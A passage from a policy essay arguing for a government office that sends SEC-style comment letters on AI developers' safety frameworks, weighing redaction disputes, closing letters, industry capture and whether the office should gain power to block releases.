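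The easiest way for the office to save time is to make fewer comments. Nobody could deal properly with 56 comments in ten business days, so the office might limit each letter to ten. It could also refuse to review a framework that contains almost nothing, as the SEC does with seriously deficient registration statements, and publish a one-page letter explaining why.

The office will sometimes be late anyway. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has marked up the blueprint line by line, objects that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Lateness would be less of a problem for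 a comment office, because no release depends on it. Until the office finished its review, its web page would show "review in progress" beside Larkfield's name, so that nobody would mistake the delay for a pass.

### Who should see the unredacted text?

When Larkfield answers the third comment, it might want to redact the name of a hacking tool that worked unusually well with its model, which would protect the public. It might also want to redact the fact that testers got past its safeguards in six hours, which would mostly protect Larkfield. An outsider who saw only the redacted text couldn't tell which redaction was which.

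The examiners therefore need the complete answer. In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology also calls for someone to settle disputes over redactions.

Anthropic's 2026 proposal contains a good test for those disputes. A member of the public should be able to reach roughly the same overall conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. This test would allow Larkfield to withhold the tool's name but not the six hours.

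Giving outsiders the full text creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions such as document review rooms and a record of every file a reviewer reads. The office could go further and have its examiners read the most sensitive material, such as Larkfield's test results, on the company's premises and take away only their notes.

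### What can readers conclude from a closing letter?

A closing letter establishes very little, and the office should make that clear. The SEC explains that its comment letters give the staff's position on one filing, are not an official expression of the Commission's views, and do not apply to other filings. Larkfield's closing letter should likewise apply only to version 3.2 of its framework, not to the next version or to any model.

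Larkfield's marketing department may still write "reviewed by the federal government" on the company's website, so the objection about false reassurance is serious. Homewood and colleagues warn that even a compliance review, which looks inside the company, could give people a false sense of security. A letter based on a few pages of correspondence deserves less trust than such a review. SEC staff closed their last review of Enron when its accounts were already false.

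Careful wording only partly solves the problem. Suppose Larkfield had answered the fourth comment by saying that it will release a Level 3 model without adequate safeguards whenever a competitor does. That answer would be clear, so Larkfield would get its closing letter and have no unresolved comments. Meanwhile, a more cautious company that wouldn't commit on some minor point would appear on the public list.

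The office can reduce the damage by starting each closing letter with a short summary of what the developer has promised. Larkfield would be much less keen to quote a letter that began, "Larkfield will release a model above Cyber Level 3 without adequate safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model."

A closing letter with a blunt summary seems better than sending no letter and publishing only the unresolved comments. Without a letter, readers couldn't tell a finished review from an abandoned one, and Larkfield would get nothing for answering well.

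### Where the comparison with the SEC is weakest

According to the SEC, CorpFin's examiners concentrate on disclosure that seems to conflict with SEC rules or accounting standards, or that seems "materially deficient in explanation or clarity". An AI office would have few settled rules to cite, but it would find plenty of unclear text in safety frameworks.

An examiner could make the second and fourth comments to Larkfield without a rulebook, because they only seek to clarify Larkfield's own words. The third is harder because no accepted standard makes it wrong to give a model three attempts at each task. METR's list of elements common to published frameworks, which includes how often developers test, who oversees them and how they update the policy, could serve as a rough checklist, so an examiner could at least ask about something missing. But the list would fit some frameworks better than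 others. Those of NVIDIA and Cohere, for instance, emphasize risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophic risks.

A proper rulebook could take years to write. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

The letters could turn into unofficial rules. If examiners ask every developer why it doesn't allow ten attempts, ten will soon become the minimum, and nobody outside the office will have had a chance to argue for five or fifty. To avoid this, the office could publish its standard questions once a year and invite objections.

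The other big difference is that investors can sell their shares after reading a critical letter, but a hospital can't escape the risk of a cyberattack by refusing to buy from Larkfield.

Somebody else has to act on the letters, and the government itself could do so. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that haven't had a recognized safety evaluation. Congress could take the milder step of requiring agencies to consider a developer's unresolved comments before buying its products. Larkfield would then have a commercial reason to answer the fourth comment. But as a closing letter becomes more valuable to a developer, issuing one becomes more like giving approval.

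### Would developers just write longer, emptier answers?

Many companies would try to answer comments with vague language, as public companies have done for decades. Larkfield's lawyers could expand "all relevant evidence" into 300 words about rigorous, multidisciplinary assessment without committing the company to anything.

The best way for an examiner to prevent a vague answer is to ask for an example of a test result that would keep a model off the market. Larkfield can easily describe its decision process in general terms, but an example is much harder to keep vague. If the company can't think of one, readers will learn that the threshold probably doesn't restrict it.

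Lawmakers could also make precise promises less risky for the company than they are under California's law. Anthropic's earlier transparency proposal included a right to cure, which would give a company 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Larkfield might be more willing to write "ten attempts" if running only nine in one test didn't immediately expose it to a lawsuit. The right to cure should cover honest mistakes but not false statements or unsafe releases, since a company can't undo the harm a release has already caused.

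### Could the industry capture the office?

Examiners would have only about a dozen companies to question, so they would soon know the people answering their letters. Many examiners would also come from those companies. The Institute for Security and Technology expects some staff to move between developers and any serious government evaluator, because few people elsewhere have the expertise. It recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods.

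Capture can also happen without anyone changing jobs. The Institute warns that a body which keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. If Larkfield has the best testing team in the industry, examiners may come to treat its methods as normal, and smaller companies will have to justify doing things differently. Large developers already face suspicion on this point. When Anthropic called for stricter rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance.

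Developers have less to gain from capturing a comment process than a licensing system, since a friendly examiner can't keep a competitor off the market. The office could make favoritism easier to prove by asking every developer the same core questions and publishing the letters side by side. If it asked Larkfield four gentle questions and a smaller competitor thirty hostile ones, the competitor could point to the letters as proof. Comparing letters wouldn't reveal a question that examiners never asked anyone because the whole industry disliked it, so the office should also let outside researchers suggest questions.

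### Would comments harden into approval?

Suppose Larkfield plans to release its model on April 8, after the second letter but before its reply is due. An examiner phones to say it would be "helpful" to wait. Larkfield postpones the release because it expects to deal with this office for years. No one has broken the law, but the office has delayed a release it had no power to delay. SEC staff did something similar with Carlyle's arbitration clause, and the Trump administration's requests to developers in June 2026 showed how easily it could happen with AI.

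A few rules would make it harder for examiners to turn comments into a veto. The law should state that no release depends on a review. Examiners should never discuss release dates, and they should put every request in writing. An examiner probably wouldn't suggest delaying a release if the suggestion had to appear on a public web page.

Congress could also openly turn the comment process into an approval process. *Certified Safe* recounts how a medicine containing a toxic ingredient killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe and gave the FDA 60 days to reject it. In 1962, after another drug disaster, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs worked. If Congress made a similar change for AI after a disaster, or preferably before one, that would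 be a democratic decision rather than a flaw in the comment process.

Some people would oppose even the first step. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafted a bill that would rely on transparency and the common law, meaning mainly lawsuits. It would also create a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. From that point of view, an office that asks questions is likely to seek more powers later. That is a fair prediction, but the bill's goal of transparency is hard to reach if nobody can ask what "adequate" means.

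### What if the developer simply refuses to change?

The previous objections all assume that the letters have some effect, but they may not have enough. In the second ending, Larkfield ignores the most important comment, gets an entry on a web page and releases its model. If someone then uses the model to shut down a hospital network, the office will have a record of asking about that risk but will not have prevented the attack.

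OpenAI's blueprint is the closest published proposal to comment without a veto. CAISI would test a model and recommend safeguards but couldn't block it, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this could work for most of the blueprint's purposes, but that it is weakest where the harm would be catastrophic, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo the event. A comment office would be weaker still, since it wouldn't test models.

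In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that policy should no longer rely on transparency. He thinks that approach was right in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and regulators might have written useless rules. Now that models pose real cybersecurity risks, he wants third-party testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also bar its proposed regulator from ever weakening the minimum standards it sets.

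There are still reasons to prefer the weaker process, at least for some questions. An official who can block a model may block a safe one, and Amodei acknowledges the argument that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated tradeoffs well. The Institute sees a benefit in not putting a single government censor between a company and its release. A refusal is also informative. Nobody knew whether Larkfield allowed exceptions until the letters showed its customers, its employees and Congress that it won't rule them out.

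Those are good reasons to send the letters, but they don't answer the objection. Knowing that Larkfield refused to answer doesn't help someone whose hospital has lost its computers. A government that wants to be able to stop a release that could kill thousands of people needs the legal power to do so, which better letters can't provide.

Lawmakers could create that power separately and keep it narrow. One option in Anthropic's 2026 proposal would let an agency act only on a list of specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency couldn't act on its own opinion of the risk, and it might have to persuade a court before acting. Congress could add a violation for any developer that releases a model above its own threshold while refusing to say whether it has met its own conditions. Larkfield could still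 choose its threshold and safeguards, but it couldn't release the model without answering the fourth comment.
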